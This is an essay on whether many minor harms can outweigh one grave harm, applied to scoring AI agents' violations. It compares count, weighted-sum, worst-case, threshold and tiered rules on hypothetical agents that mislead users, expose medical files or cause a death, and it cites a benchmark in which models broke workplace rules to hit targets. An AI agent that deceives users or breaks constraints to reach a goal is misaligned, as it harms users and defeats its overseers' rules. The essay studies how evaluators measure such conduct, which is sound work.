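# Whether many minor harms can outweigh one grave harm when scoring the behavior of AI agents

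## How an agent's harms become one score

In moral philosophy, aggregation means combining harms to different people so that together they can outweigh a harm to someone else. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s over when, if ever, this is legitimate. The question now also matters for testing AI agents, which are programs, usually built around a language model, that act on a user's behalf by sending messages, editing files or spending money. Testers record what an agent does wrong and often turn the record into one number so that they can compare agents. To do this, they have to decide, knowingly or not, whether enough small harms can count for more than one grave harm.

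Philosophers usually introduce the question with two imaginary rescues. In the first, a rescuer can either save one young person from death or spare some number of other people a mild headache. In the second, the rescuer can either save the young person or save some number of other people from losing both legs. In each case, is there any number of other people so large that the rescuer ought to help them and let the young person die?

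Mann (2022), in *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices*, traces the headache case to a 1997 article by the philosopher Alastair Norcross. The case has many variants. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, sets one death against many people who would be bedridden for life, and Horton (2021), in *Partial aggregation in ethics*, uses paralysis and migraines. Whatever the details, most people say no to the headaches and yes to the legs. Voorhoeve, in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, reports an online survey of 532 people in which 63.9 percent answered this way, with paraplegia in place of lost legs. In the same survey, 31.2 percent said no to both questions and 4.1 percent said yes to both. The respondents were mostly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, and Voorhoeve suspects that people with an interest in aggregation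 were more likely to reply. Kneer and Viehoff also found this pair of answers to be widespread in three experiments with 383 participants.

People seem to answer the two questions differently because they let numbers matter only when the harms are close enough in seriousness. A headache is trivial beside a death, but the loss of one's legs is not. Voorhoeve makes this less vague by asking what each person could decently want if they were as partial to their own interests as morality allows. Someone about to become paraplegic may spend their own money on a cure even if the same money would save a stranger's life, but someone about to get a headache may not. Each person facing paraplegia therefore has a claim that can compete with the dying person's, and enough such claims can together outweigh it, while the headache sufferers have no such claims to combine.

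*Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation* (Zhang 2024) takes from John Rawls an objection to pooling itself, that a theory which lets some people's larger total gains offset other people's losses does not take seriously that they are separate people. However many people get headaches, none of them suffers anything worse than a headache. But the same reasoning, taken far enough, would also count against letting many lost legs outweigh one death, since nobody who loses a leg dies. Most people accept pooling in some cases and not others, and it is not obvious that any such position is stable.

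### Three agents

The rescue cases are about what someone ought to do, and they bear on scoring because people use scores to choose between agents. If two agents could do the same job, whoever picks one also picks, roughly, which harms will happen, much as the rescuer does.

Three hypothetical agents, A, B and C, each run 1,000 episodes, where an episode is one run of an agent on one task. A violation is an action that the evaluator marks as harmful or wrong and classifies as minor, moderate or grave.

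Agent A commits 900 minor violations, each a misleading reply that wastes a few minutes of a user's time. Agent B commits 40 minor violations of the same kind and one grave violation, an action that leads to a death. Agent C commits 12 moderate violations, each of which exposes someone's private medical file.

The example assumes that no episode contains more than one violation, so counting violations gives the same result as counting episodes that contain one. It also assumes that every violation harms a different person. If agent A misled the same user 900 times, and the user lost three minutes each time, that user would lose 45 hours. That is a serious harm to one person, and nobody disputes that a person's own losses add up. Philosophers disagree about whether the losses add up to anything comparable when 900 users lose three minutes each.

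Some ways of scoring also need a severity weight, the number that sets how much one violation of a given kind counts. Let the weights be 1 for a minor violation, 8 for a moderate one and 24 for a grave one. In *First, do NOHARM*, a benchmark of medical advice from language models, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) applied these weights to mild, moderate and severe harms to patients. They chose them because they kept the ranking of models stable.

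### Five scoring rules

The count score is the number of violations, whatever their severity. Agent C has 12, agent B has 41 and agent A has 900, so the order from best to worst is C, B, A. The death in B's record counts as much as one misleading reply. Evaluators sometimes disregard severity on purpose. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous agents, treats minor and severe violations alike, on the ground that an agent that takes even one forbidden and irreversible action is unfit for use. Its score is not a plain count, though, because a violation lowers the whole score for the task.

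The weighted-sum score adds up the severity weights of all violations, or takes their mean per episode. The arithmetic for the three agents is short:

- A: 900 × 1 = 900
- B: 40 × 1 + 1 × 24 = 64
- C: 12 × 8 = 96

Now the order is B, C, A, and the agent that caused a death ranks best. The per-episode means (0.9 for A, 0.064 for B and 0.096 for C) give the same order because all three agents ran the same number of episodes. If the numbers differed, the mean would be fairer, since a sum goes up the longer an agent runs. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) uses a score of this type, deducting 0.15 for each low-severity violation in a task and 0.30 for each high-severity one, up to a cap.

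B's first place is, in a sense, a mistake in the weights. A scale of 1, 8 and 24 makes one death equal to 24 misleading replies or three exposed medical files, and hardly anyone would accept either rate if they had to state it openly. The obvious fix is a larger weight for grave violations. If that weight rises above 56, B drops behind C, and if it rises above 860, B also drops behind A. The weight for moderate violations matters just as much. Even if a grave violation must weigh more than a moderate one and a moderate one more than a minor one, an evaluator can produce all six orders of the three agents by choosing the numbers. Weights of 1, 76 and 200, for example, put B first, A second and C last. Choosing a weighted sum therefore settles very little about the ranking until someone sets the weights, which means deciding how many lost minutes are as bad as a death.

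The worst-case score is the severity of the single worst violation. It is 1 for A, 8 for C and 24 for B, so the order from best to worst is A, C, B. Agent A would get the same score for one misleading reply as for 900, and agent B would get the same score for ten deaths as for one. The score also depends heavily on luck. If B's true rate of grave violations is one in 1,000 episodes, a fresh test of 1,000 episodes would include no grave violation about 37 percent of the time, and B would then tie with A.

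An evaluator can also take the maximum within each task. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) keep only the worst violation in each task and then average over the tasks that contain one. This differs from taking a single maximum across all tasks, because the average depends on how many tasks have violations of each severity. In the example, no episode has more than one violation, so only the averaging would affect the score.

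The threshold rate is the share of episodes with a violation at or above a set severity. If the evaluator sets the line at moderate, A has a rate of 0, B has 0.1 percent (one episode in 1,000) and C has 1.2 percent, so the order from best to worst is A, B, C. A's 900 misleading replies fall below the line and don't affect the score, while a death and an exposed file, both above it, count equally. The ranking depends on where the line is set. If it is set at minor, the threshold rate equals the count score divided by 1,000. If it is set at grave, A and C tie at zero and B ranks last.

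With a tiered score, the evaluator compares grave violations first and uses lesser ones only to break ties. B has one grave violation and the others have none, so B ranks last regardless of any lesser violations. A and C tie, so the evaluator compares their weighted sums of lesser violations, which are 900 for A and 96 for C. The final order is C, A, B. This order depends on the number of tiers. If the evaluator used three, comparing moderate violations before minor ones, A would rank ahead of C because A has no moderate violations.

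| Scoring rule | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count score | 900 | 41 | 12 | C, B, A |
| Weighted-sum score | 900 | 64 | 96 | B, C, A |
| Worst-case score | 1 | 24 | 8 | A, C, B |
| Threshold rate (moderate or worse) | 0% | 0.1% | 1.2% | A, B, C |
| Tiered score (grave, then weighted sum of the rest) | 0, then 900 | 1, then 40 | 0, then 96 | C, A, B |

Every agent ranks first under at least one rule and last under another, even if everyone agrees on what the logs record.

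The example was built to make the scoring rules disagree, but they can also rank real models differently. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) tested twelve language models in 40 workplace scenarios, each with two versions, where breaking a rule was the easy way to hit a target. A panel of language models scored the severity of each run from 0 to 5, where 3 or more meant an intentional violation. The main measure was a threshold rate, the share of runs scoring 3 or above. They also reported mean severity.

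By the threshold rate, Meta's Llama-4-Maverick was the second-best of the twelve, with 16.2 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was third, with 21.2 percent. By mean severity, GPT-5.5 was second, with 0.71, and Llama-4-Maverick fell to tenth, with 1.68. Even if all of Llama-4-Maverick's runs above the threshold had scored the maximum of 5, they would account for only 0.81 of its mean. At least 0.87 must therefore come from runs below the threshold, which is more than GPT-5.5's entire mean. Which of the two models behaved better depends on whether a large amount of lesser misconduct should count against a model.

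Horton sorts the philosophers' views by their answers to two questions like the ones about headaches and legs. The answer to both is yes on fully aggregative views and no on non-aggregative views. Partially aggregative views are attempts to justify the mixed answer that most people give. There are two rather different ways to reach that answer, so four positions matter for scoring.

The additive view holds that enough small harms outweigh any large one, so the rescuer ought to let one person die to prevent enough headaches, though the number may be enormous. The worst-off view holds that harms to different people do not add up, so the gravest individual harm decides and the rescuer saves the young person in both cases. The relevance view holds that lesser harms add up against a greater one only if they are comparably serious, so lost legs can count against a life but headaches cannot. The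 lexical threshold view holds that no number of harms below a certain severity can outweigh one harm above it, so the comparison depends on which side of that fixed line each harm falls.

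## The view that enough small harms outweigh any large one

An evaluator who adds up finite severity weights takes the additive view, even if they have never considered whether enough headaches could outweigh a death. According to Kelleher's *Relevance and Non-Consequentialist Aggregation* (2014), most consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, accept this view and most other moral philosophers reject it.

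### The break-even number

Suppose a minor violation has weight *m* and a grave one has weight *g*, both positive and finite. Then *N* minor violations have a total weight of *N* × *m*, which exceeds *g* when *N* is greater than *g*/*m*. If a misleading reply has weight 1 and a death has weight 24, 25 misleading replies outweigh one death. A larger finite weight for a death only raises the number needed, so at a weight of one million, 1,000,001 misleading replies outweigh it.

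Among the three agents, B falls behind C once *g* is above 56 and behind A once it is above 860. But no choice of *g* settles the matter for good, since A falls behind B again if it misleads enough people:

| Weight of a grave violation | Score of agent B | Order, best first | Minor violations that would put A behind B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 64 | B, C, A | 65 |
| 57 | 97 | C, B, A | 98 |
| 861 | 901 | C, A, B | 902 |
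| 1,000,000 | 1,000,040 | C, A, B | 1,000,041 |

A large enough weight on grave violations can prevent this problem in a particular test, but the problem returns when grave violations are rare. In a test of 1,000 episodes with at most one violation each, no agent can commit more than 1,000 minor violations, so a grave weight above 960 puts B behind every agent whose violations are all minor. But if an agent causes one death in a million episodes and the weight of a death is 1,000, the deaths add only 0.001 to its mean severity per episode. An agent whose only harm is misleading one user in every 500 episodes has a mean of 0.002 and ranks worse.

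Whether that result is absurd depends on the weight. The additive view requires only that some finite number of small harms outweighs a large one, so someone who holds it can still think a death is worse than ten billion misleading replies. B's first place under the weights 1, 8 and 24 is therefore not an objection to the view itself.

The view is also about which outcome is worse, not what anyone may do. Norcross points out in *Comparing Harms* (1997) that a person who believes in moral restrictions on killing can agree that a vast number of headaches is worse than one death and still deny that anyone may kill to prevent them. So an evaluator can add up harms without approving of an agent that kills one person to help many others. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern make a similar point in *Quantifying Harm* (2022) with a healthy man, Billy, whose organs could save five patients. If harm is measured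 against everyone's current health, taking Billy's organs harms him and leaving him alone harms nobody, so leaving him alone produces less total harm.

### One death, five million risks and five million headaches

The best-known argument for the additive view starts from common intuitions. *Great Harms from small benefits grow* (Norcross, 1998) describes a billion people who will each have a moderate headache for the next 24 hours unless a young woman called Agnes dies of a fever. The headaches have no side effects, and nothing else can prevent or relieve them. A passer-by has antibiotics that would save Agnes. Nearly everyone thinks the passer-by should give them to her, and many would explain this by the principle, which Norcross calls Worse, that one premature death is, other things being equal, worse than any number of such headaches.

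His case against this principle runs in four steps:

1. It is better that one person dies than that five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of dying.
2. It is better that five million people each run that risk than that each of them has a moderate headache for 24 hours.
3. If one outcome is better than a second and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third.
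4. So it is better that one person dies than that five million people have a moderate headache for 24 hours.

The conclusion contradicts Worse, and Agnes's case has two hundred times as many headaches as the argument needs.

To support the step from one death to five million risks, Norcross imagines a city whose five million inhabitants each run a small risk of dying from a poisonous gas. The expected number of deaths is five, and if the risks are independent, the chance that no more than one person dies is about 4 percent. To compare the risks with headaches, he imagines five million people who each drive out to get headache medicine, a trip that he assumes carries a one-in-a-million risk of death and that few people would call reckless.

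The example of the drivers also suggests a way to set severity weights. Someone who accepts a one-in-a-million risk of death to avoid a headache, and who weighs risks in proportion to their size, must regard their own death as less than a million times as bad as the headache. An evaluator could apply the same reasoning to misleading replies that waste a few minutes. If the largest risk of death that informed users would run to avoid one such reply were one in 50 million, a death would weigh as much as 50 million misleading replies. That figure is invented, but any weight of this size puts B's score in the millions, while A's is still 900. The additive view then ranks A and B as most people would want.

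Beckers and colleagues reply that the argument depends on how people misjudge small risks. Drivers know from experience that they nearly always get home, so they treat the risk of the drive as zero. A poisonous gas is new and frightening, so people who read about it give the same one-in-a-million probability far too much weight. On this account, people have two different risks in mind when they accept the two comparisons, so they can consistently hold that a death is worse than any number of headaches.

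Beckers and colleagues build this into a formula. They multiply each possible harm by a weight that reflects how people treat its probability, rather than by the probability itself. In their example, a driverless car can travel at the speed limit, with a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash, or at 80 percent of the limit, with half that chance. They give a quick arrival a value of 1, a slower one 0.9 and a fatal crash minus one million. The expected value is then about 0 at the limit and about 0.4 at the lower speed. Most people in the example still want the faster car after hearing the numbers, and the formula matches their preference once it treats the tiny chance of a crash as zero.

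This is a plausible explanation of why people make these judgments, but it is less clear that it weakens the additive view. If people exaggerate the danger of the gas, correcting their mistake still leaves five expected deaths against one. The comparison between risks and headaches is more vulnerable to this objection, since someone who had been treating the risk of driving as zero might, after thinking about it, stay at home with the headache. But many people who understand what one in a million means would still go out for the medicine, and the argument still holds for them. An evaluator with enough logs can also count how often each harm happened instead of relying on anyone's feeling for small probabilities.

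A critic might also object that each driver runs a risk to relieve their own headache, whereas Agnes would die to relieve other people's. People can make the first kind of trade for themselves, the critic might say, but nobody can make the second kind on Agnes's behalf. However, about five of the five million drivers will die. If five deaths are worse than any number of headaches, it would be better for all the drivers to stay at home, even though each of them, knowing the odds, would rather go. The critic can instead reject the comparison with the gas because nobody in the city faces more than a tiny risk while the one person faces certain death, but that means choosing five expected deaths over one.

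### Speed limits

Norcross's earlier article also has an argument that doesn't involve headache medicine. Suppose that a national speed limit of 50 miles per hour in the United States would save many lives each year, and that its main drawback would be longer journeys for many people. Most people don't think it wrong to go without such a limit, so they seem to accept that added convenience for many can outweigh the deaths of a few. Some readers respond that the country ought to impose the limit. Norcross answers that the same reasoning supports a limit of 40 or 30, and eventually a ban on private cars, and that very few people would go that far.

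He then looks for a difference between the two cases that would let someone accept the road deaths but still say that headaches can never outweigh a life. He considers eight and rejects them all. Several concern the victims. One is that nobody can tell which people would have lived under a lower speed limit, but not knowing who the victims are does not seem to matter. If accidents had killed almost everyone in New York, a governor who bombed the city without finding out who was still alive would act no better than one who listed the survivors and then killed them.

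There may be no fact about who would have lived. Norcross describes two prisoners who are both due to die by poison gas, and a computer that will spare one of them, chosen by a truly random process at the last second. An official unplugs the computer, and both die. There is no fact about which prisoner he killed, yet what he did is as bad as killing one person.

Other proposals rely on consent, since the victims live in a democracy, benefit from faster travel, and know that driving is dangerous. But children can't vote and often have no say in whether they travel by car, and some victims never go near a car and die of the pollution from the extra fuel. The headache case would also look no better if the victim were one of the headache sufferers and got relief just before she died. Nor does it matter that the road deaths are only very probable, because the headache case would be just as troubling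 if the victim had one chance in a thousand of surviving.

The remaining proposals, which have the most support among philosophers, are that killing is worse than letting someone die and that intending a death is worse than foreseeing it. Norcross argues that these distinctions would have to be absolute to rule out killing someone for the sake of convenience. If killing one person is as bad as letting a hundred die, a proportionately larger gain in convenience could still justify the killing. If killing one person is worse than letting any number die, then a sharpshooter may not kill one man to stop a bomb that will destroy all life on Earth, including that man's.

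Norcross also gives a version of the headache case in which neither distinction applies. Fred is hurrying to catch a train with the only cure for a town's headaches when he passes a baby drowning in a pond. If he walks on, he neither kills the baby nor intends its death, yet to most people it seems no more acceptable than before to say that some number of headaches would justify his choice.

Norcross admits that there may be a difference he has not found. One possibility is that faster roads repeatedly save time for the same people. A commuter who saves ten minutes on each of 250 working days saves about 42 hours a year, which is not a trivial benefit. Speed limits may then show only that many fairly large benefits can outweigh a death. We can avoid this problem by imagining a road that each driver uses only once. If a speed limit on that road saved one driver's life but added an hour to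 each of fifty million drivers' trips, many people would probably still think it too strict, but fewer people have a settled opinion about that road than about real ones.

Choosing an agent for wide use is more like setting a speed limit than like meeting Agnes, because nobody knows beforehand whom the agent will harm, each user runs a small risk, and most users gain something. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that principles which forbid adding up harms work only for a handful of odd cases. Nearly all unintended harm comes from ordinary activities that put others at some risk, and she argues that applying those principles to such activities would rule out all action.

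Someone could accept everything about roads and still feel certain that Agnes should live. Schönherr (2017), in *Still Lives for Headaches*, thinks this certainty should not settle the question in advance. Some philosophers, including Norcross and John Broome, accept that enough headaches can outweigh a good life, and if the best arguments against that conclusion fail, that is some evidence for it. Norcross also argues for it with a chain of harms, each slightly less bad than the one before, that runs from a death down to a headache. His argument works only if every link holds and "worse than" is transitive.

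### The same choice made many times

Derek Parfit, a British moral philosopher, argued against refusing to add up small harms by asking what would happen if people kept refusing. In *Justifiability to each person* (2003), he considers the claim that we ought to give one person another year of life rather than give any number of other people one more minute each. The claim sounds reasonable because an extra minute is hardly worth having and an extra year is worth a great deal.

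A year has 525,600 minutes. Suppose a community of 1,051,201 people repeatedly chooses between giving one person an extra year and giving everyone else an extra minute each, and each member has one turn as the person who could have the year. If the community always chooses the year, each person gains 525,600 minutes and misses 1,051,200, which leaves everyone with one year less than if the community had always chosen the minutes. The same arithmetic applies to pain. If the community always spares one person a year of pain and lets the others suffer a minute each, everyone ends up with an extra year of pain.

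Critics can reply that a policy may be harmless when people follow it once and bad when they follow it a million times, just as one glass of wine is fine and thirty in an evening are dangerous. But the thirtieth glass is dangerous because of the other twenty-nine, whereas the minutes in Parfit's example do not interact. The year that one person gains and the minutes that the others miss are worth the same whatever happened on the previous turn. This makes it hard to say at which turn the choice becomes wrong, unless it was wrong from the start.

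Patrick Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, rejects the assumption behind that last step. He defends partially aggregative views against related objections by Horton. He argues that the problem comes from principles about how to judge a sequence of choices, and he thinks those principles are false for independent reasons. If he is right, a person may favor the large benefit in a single case without having to favor it every time.

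Parfit's example also depends on everyone taking a turn. The years and the minutes go to the same people, so each can compare what they gained with what they missed, and the comparison comes out the same for all. An AI agent's harms fall on different people. The person who dies because of agent B gets nothing in return for the misleading replies that other users were spared. Someone who takes the additive view can answer that, before the agent is in use, each user has a chance of being that person, and it is rational for each to want the agent with the smaller expected total of harm. But this returns the argument to risk, and the critic can again object that a small chance of death for everyone is different from the death of a particular person.

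Parfit (2017) used a case with larger stakes to argue against the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who claims that nobody can reasonably reject a moral principle by pointing to the number of people it would burden. Suppose a principle tells doctors to give one person twenty more years of life rather than give five more years to each of a thousand others. Parfit argues that the thousand could reasonably reject it. Many opponents of the additive view would agree, because five years is a serious loss even beside twenty, so this case is weaker evidence than the one about minutes that trivial harms add up.

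### Which severity numbers an evaluator can add

The additive view needs numbers that show how much worse one level of harm is than another. Suppose two evaluators agree that a grave violation is worse than a moderate one and a moderate one worse than a minor one, but one scores minor, moderate and grave violations as 1, 8 and 24 and the other as 1, 2 and 3. With the second set, agent A's total is still 900, B's is 43 and C's is 24, so first place moves from B to C even though the evaluators agree on the order of the harms. The worst-case ranking does not change, because it depends only on which level is higher, and any numbers that rise with severity preserve that order.

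| Weights (minor, moderate, grave) | Sums for A, B, C | Order by weighted sum | Order by worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 8, 24 | 900, 64, 96 | B, C, A | A, C, B |
| 1, 2, 3 | 900, 43, 24 | C, B, A | A, C, B |
| 11, 18, 34 | 9,900, 474, 216 | C, B, A | A, C, B |
| 1, 1, 1 | 900, 41, 12 | C, B, A | three-way tie |

The third row adds 10 to each of the original weights. The gaps between the weights stay the same, but the order of the agents changes, because each violation adds another 10 to an agent's score and the agents have different numbers of violations. Multiplying all the weights by 10 would not change the order. An evaluator therefore has to get right how many times worse one harm is than another, with no harm counted as zero. A ranking of the harms does not give these ratios.

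Rating scales do not automatically show how many times worse one harm is than another. The philosopher Larry Temkin used a pain scale from 1 for a mildly annoying hangnail to 100 for excruciating torture, and put a moderately uncomfortable limp at 11. This makes torture about nine times as bad as the limp. Norcross disagrees. He once tore the ligaments in his ankle, and in his judgment the fresh injury was far more than nine times as bad as the limp he had while recovering, though a skilled torturer could have made him feel something many times worse than the injury. People can put harms in the right order on a scale from 1 to 100, or from 0 to 5, and still rate the worst ones much too close to the rest. If they do, the mean of their ratings gives the gravest harms too little influence. Li and colleagues used a 0-to-5 scale when they ranked GPT-5.5 above Llama-4-Maverick by mean severity,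 and that mean treats the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 4 to 5.

Adding up harms also ignores who suffers them. Beckers and colleagues compare two policies that each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people out of 100,000. One policy harms people selected at random, and the other harms only members of a poor minority. The totals are equal, but most people would feel very differently about the two policies. The total is also the same whether one person is certain to suffer a unit of harm or each of *n* people has a one in *n* chance of suffering it.

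Their remedy is to keep the sum but add a fixed penalty whenever the average harm to some identifiable group exceeds the overall average by more than a set amount. A group can be a single person, and they suggest that the premature death in Norcross's argument seems so bad partly because it singles someone out. If the penalty is large enough, a policy that singles out nobody always scores better than one that does. If every policy singles somebody out, the penalty applies to all of them and they are ranked by the sum alone. With a modest penalty, the view is still mostly additive, since enough headaches will outweigh the penalty and the death together. An evaluator whose penalty is larger than any possible total in effect gives harm that singles someone out priority over all other harm.

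The last row of the table is the count score, a weighted sum in which every violation has the same weight. Its break-even ratio is 1, so two misleading replies count for more than one death. Hardly anyone would defend that as a judgment about harm. Norcross, who defends the additive view in its general form, says only that some finite number of headaches outweighs a life, and his argument uses five million. Giving every violation the same weight is still a decision about how bad each one is, though evaluators may prefer a count because it seems to spare them that decision. For agents A and B, equal weights are a much stranger choice than weights of 1 and 24. Equal weights do no damage if the violations are all of one kind, as when an evaluator compares agents only on how often they mislead users.

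## The view that harms to different people do not add up

A weighted sum combines harms into a total that no single person suffers, such as the 45 hours that agent A's 900 users lose between them. The philosopher John Taurek thought such totals have no moral importance. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), he argued that a rescuer who can save either one stranger or five others has no reason to choose the five merely because there are more of them.

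### No one suffers the total

Taurek calls the one person David. David's death would be worse for David, and each of the five deaths would be worse for the person who died. Taurek refuses to call the five deaths worse than David's unless he can say for whom, or for what purpose, they are worse. No one would suffer all five deaths, so they would not be five times as bad for anyone.

He makes the same point about pain. He imagines a crowd whose members each face a minor pain and who appeal to the awful sum of pain the group will suffer. He calls such thinking confused at best and typically outrageous. In a passage quoted in *Counting the Numbers Fairly* (2012), he says that it is natural to compare one person's pain with that of any single member of the group, but not to add up the group's separate pains. Philosophers now call this pairwise comparison. The rescuer compares people two at a time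 and chooses the option that makes the largest individual loss as small as possible.

When the choice is between saving one person's life and saving five others, comparing any two of the six people gives no reason to favor either side, because each stands to lose their life. Taurek would toss a coin, which gives everyone the same chance. Sanders applies this rule to a choice between one person and ten billion, again giving each person a fifty-fifty chance to live.

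Taurek also argues that David would be allowed to save himself if the choice were his. Taurek assumes that whatever is permissible for David is permissible for a stranger choosing on his behalf, so the stranger may save David too. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, rejects this assumption. He argues that people may give some priority to their own lives because those lives are theirs, and a stranger does not have that reason. The same assumption also leads Taurek to deny that a rescuer ought to save one stranger's life rather than another stranger's arm. On the worst-off view, the rescuer ought to save the life. That view accepts only Taurek's refusal to add harms, and combines it with a rule that the larger individual loss comes first.

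### The technician in the transmitter room

T. M. Scanlon comes closer to the worst-off view. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he holds that an act must be justifiable to each affected person individually, so people cannot object by pointing to their numbers. *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (Sakamoto, 2025) quotes his best-known case, in which Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. Electrical equipment has mashed his hand and is giving him extremely painful shocks. To free him, someone must turn off the transmitter for 15 minutes during a World Cup match with an hour left. His injury will not get worse if he waits. Scanlon concludes that Jones should not have to wait, however many people are watching.

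If a hundred million people are watching, turning off the transmitter means they miss 25 million hours of football in total, and on the additive view some audience is large enough to make Jones wait. On Scanlon's view, the rescuer must justify the choice to each viewer separately, and each can complain only of missing 15 minutes, while Jones can complain of an hour of agony. Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne point out in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off* that Scanlon's verdict in favor of Jones does not depend on his being the worst-off person involved, as he may have had a better life than most of the viewers.

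Scanlon disagrees with Taurek about equal harms. According to *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, he, Parfit and Frances Kamm have all argued that equal concern for everyone requires giving more weight to a larger number of people. Scanlon also suggests that a lesser harm may count if it is serious enough to be relevant to the greater one, and the relevance view developed from this suggestion.

The case is persuasive partly because Jones is already hurt. Before the match, the station accepted a small risk of an accident like his, much as a country accepts some risk of crashes when it sets a speed limit, and few viewers would say that the station should not have broadcast the match. The case therefore gives weaker support for using a worst-case score to choose agents than for rescuing Jones.

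### Parfit's reply

Parfit answers that a sum of suffering can exist without any one person suffering all of it. Someone might decide that having fifty minor headaches would be worse than having one migraine, meaning that the headaches together involve more suffering. Taurek does not object to this comparison within one life. If fifty different people each have one of the headaches, and each headache is about as bad as before, the headaches together still involve about as much suffering. Taurek is right that they do not give anyone a migraine, but people who add them claim only that together they are as bad as one.

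C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian writer, had made a claim like Taurek's. If two people in a room have equally bad toothaches, he argued, nobody there has a toothache twice as bad, so even a million fellow sufferers would add no more pain. Parfit asks why pains must be felt by one person to add up but need not be felt at one moment. If they had to be felt at one moment, the worst possible sum of suffering would be an instant of pain too short for anyone to mind. Parfit suspects that Lewis confused his factual claim about the amount of pain with the moral claim that a million people's pain is no worse than the same pain in one person. He can think of nobody besides Lewis and Taurek who accepts the moral claim.

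Parfit takes more seriously the claim that we ought to save one person from a great harm rather than any number of people from much smaller harms. Someone can believe this without refusing to add harms together, because they may want to help whoever would be worst off. Parfit separates the two motives with an example in which we can either save one person with arthritis from going blind or save any number of blind people from arthritis. Blindness is much the greater loss, but whoever we fail to help will end up both blind and arthritic. People who would not always help the one person care about how badly off someone ends up, and the size of the loss matters to them only when it affects that.

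A severity score usually records the size of the loss. If one agent loses 500 dollars belonging to a rich customer and another loses 500 dollars that a tenant needed for rent, the two agents get the same worst-case score unless the evaluator has graded the consequences for each victim. An evaluator who uses the worst-case score out of concern for the worst off is therefore often measuring the largest loss rather than how badly off the victims are.

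Parfit also offers people who side with Jones a way to keep their verdict and still add up harms to different people. They can say that the urgency of a person's claim does not always match how bad the outcome is. The suffering of a million people would then be worse than the suffering of one, but one person in agony could still have the first claim to help. If the harms are equal, Parfit favors helping the larger number: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

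### Whether a view like Taurek's can rank outcomes

Even someone who refuses to add harms may need to put outcomes in order. Muñoz (2022), in *The Many, the Few, and the Nature of Value*, asks whether Taurek can do so consistently. Suppose that a drug can save Betty, who needs all of it, or Aaron and Alex, who need half each. Muñoz attributes two principles to Taurek, and they conflict with transitivity:

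- **Pareto:** an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for no one. Saving Aaron and Alex is therefore better than saving Aaron alone.
- **Tradeoffs:** if two outcomes differ only in which of two separate groups suffers a similar harm, neither is better. Saving Aaron alone is therefore as good as saving Betty, and saving Betty is as good as saving Aaron and Alex.
- **Transitivity:** if one outcome is at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, the first is at least as good as the third. Saving Aaron alone is therefore at least as good as saving Aaron and Alex, which contradicts Pareto.

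Weyma Lübbe and several others think that Taurek can avoid the inconsistency. They argue that saving Aaron alone wastes half the drug while Alex dies, so it should rank below saving Betty, which makes the order consistent. Muñoz objects that if a hundred people each need one percent of the drug, Lübbe's order ranks saving 99 of them below saving Betty, although two people die in the first case and a hundred in the second. Muñoz also argues that a needless death is no worse for the person who dies than an unavoidable one, so Taurek, who always asks for whom an outcome is worse, cannot easily object to the waste itself.

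The last objection is the most damaging. Suppose Alice and Boris also need the drug, and that Aaron, Alex and Alice need a third of it each while Betty and Boris need half each. A rescuer who saves only Aaron, only Aaron and Alex, or only Betty would then waste some of the drug. Waste no longer distinguishes these outcomes, so the contradiction returns.

Muñoz concludes that Taurek has to give up transitivity, but he does not think this makes the view nonsense. At least where the harms are equal, the view produces no cycles in which each outcome is better than the next. Ordinary preferences can look similar, since someone who finds coffee and tea equally good may prefer a slightly better coffee to the first one without preferring it to the tea. Taurek's view is strange because no improvement is ever big enough to break such a tie. Saving a hundred people is far better than saving one of them,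 yet on his view it is no better than saving Betty, who is not among them. Muñoz describes a milder version in which numbers count once the totals differ by more than a set margin.

Giving every agent one fixed number always produces a transitive ranking, and Taurek's view does not, so no such score can express it. Muñoz instead represents the view with a list of numbers, one for each person, and one list ranks above another only if it is higher for someone and lower for no one. This would be nearly useless for scoring agents, because two agents seldom harm the same people and so almost every pair would tie.

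### What the worst-case score inherits

The worst-case score avoids the contradiction by dropping Pareto. An agent with one grave violation gets the same score as an agent with a hundred, even if the first agent's victim is also among the second's. Taurek himself would reject that tie, because the second agent is worse for 99 people and better for nobody.

Leximin is the usual fix. The evaluator sorts each agent's episodes from most to least severe and compares the two agents' worst episodes. If these tie, the evaluator compares the next-worst episodes, and so on. In symbols, let *s*(1) ≥ *s*(2) ≥ … ≥ *s*(*n*) be an agent's sorted severities over *n* episodes. At the first position *k* where the two agents' lists differ, the agent with the smaller *s*(*k*) ranks better.

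Agent B has one death, so its list begins 24, 1, 1. An agent with a hundred deaths has a list that begins 24, 24, 24, and it ranks below B because its second entry is higher. Leximin satisfies Pareto and transitivity but violates Tradeoffs, because the number of harms affects the ranking when the harms are equal. A, B and C differ at the first position, so leximin ranks them in the same order as the worst-case score does. When all agents run the same number of episodes and severity has only three levels, leximin gives the same order as a tiered score with three tiers.

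Under leximin, no number of lesser harms can outweigh one greater harm, so an agent that exposes a medical file in each of its 1,000 episodes still ranks above B, which caused one death. The ranking also depends on how finely the evaluator grades severity. If one agent causes a single harm of severity 25 and another causes a thousand harms of severity 24, the first agent ranks worse, even if graders could not reliably tell a 24 from a 25.

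Chance matters as much here as before. Suppose two agents each cause a death in one episode out of 1,000 on average, and each runs 1,000 episodes. They will cause different numbers of deaths in about 69 percent of such tests, and leximin will then rank them by that chance difference, regardless of what else they did.

### The theorem of Fleurbaey and Tungodden

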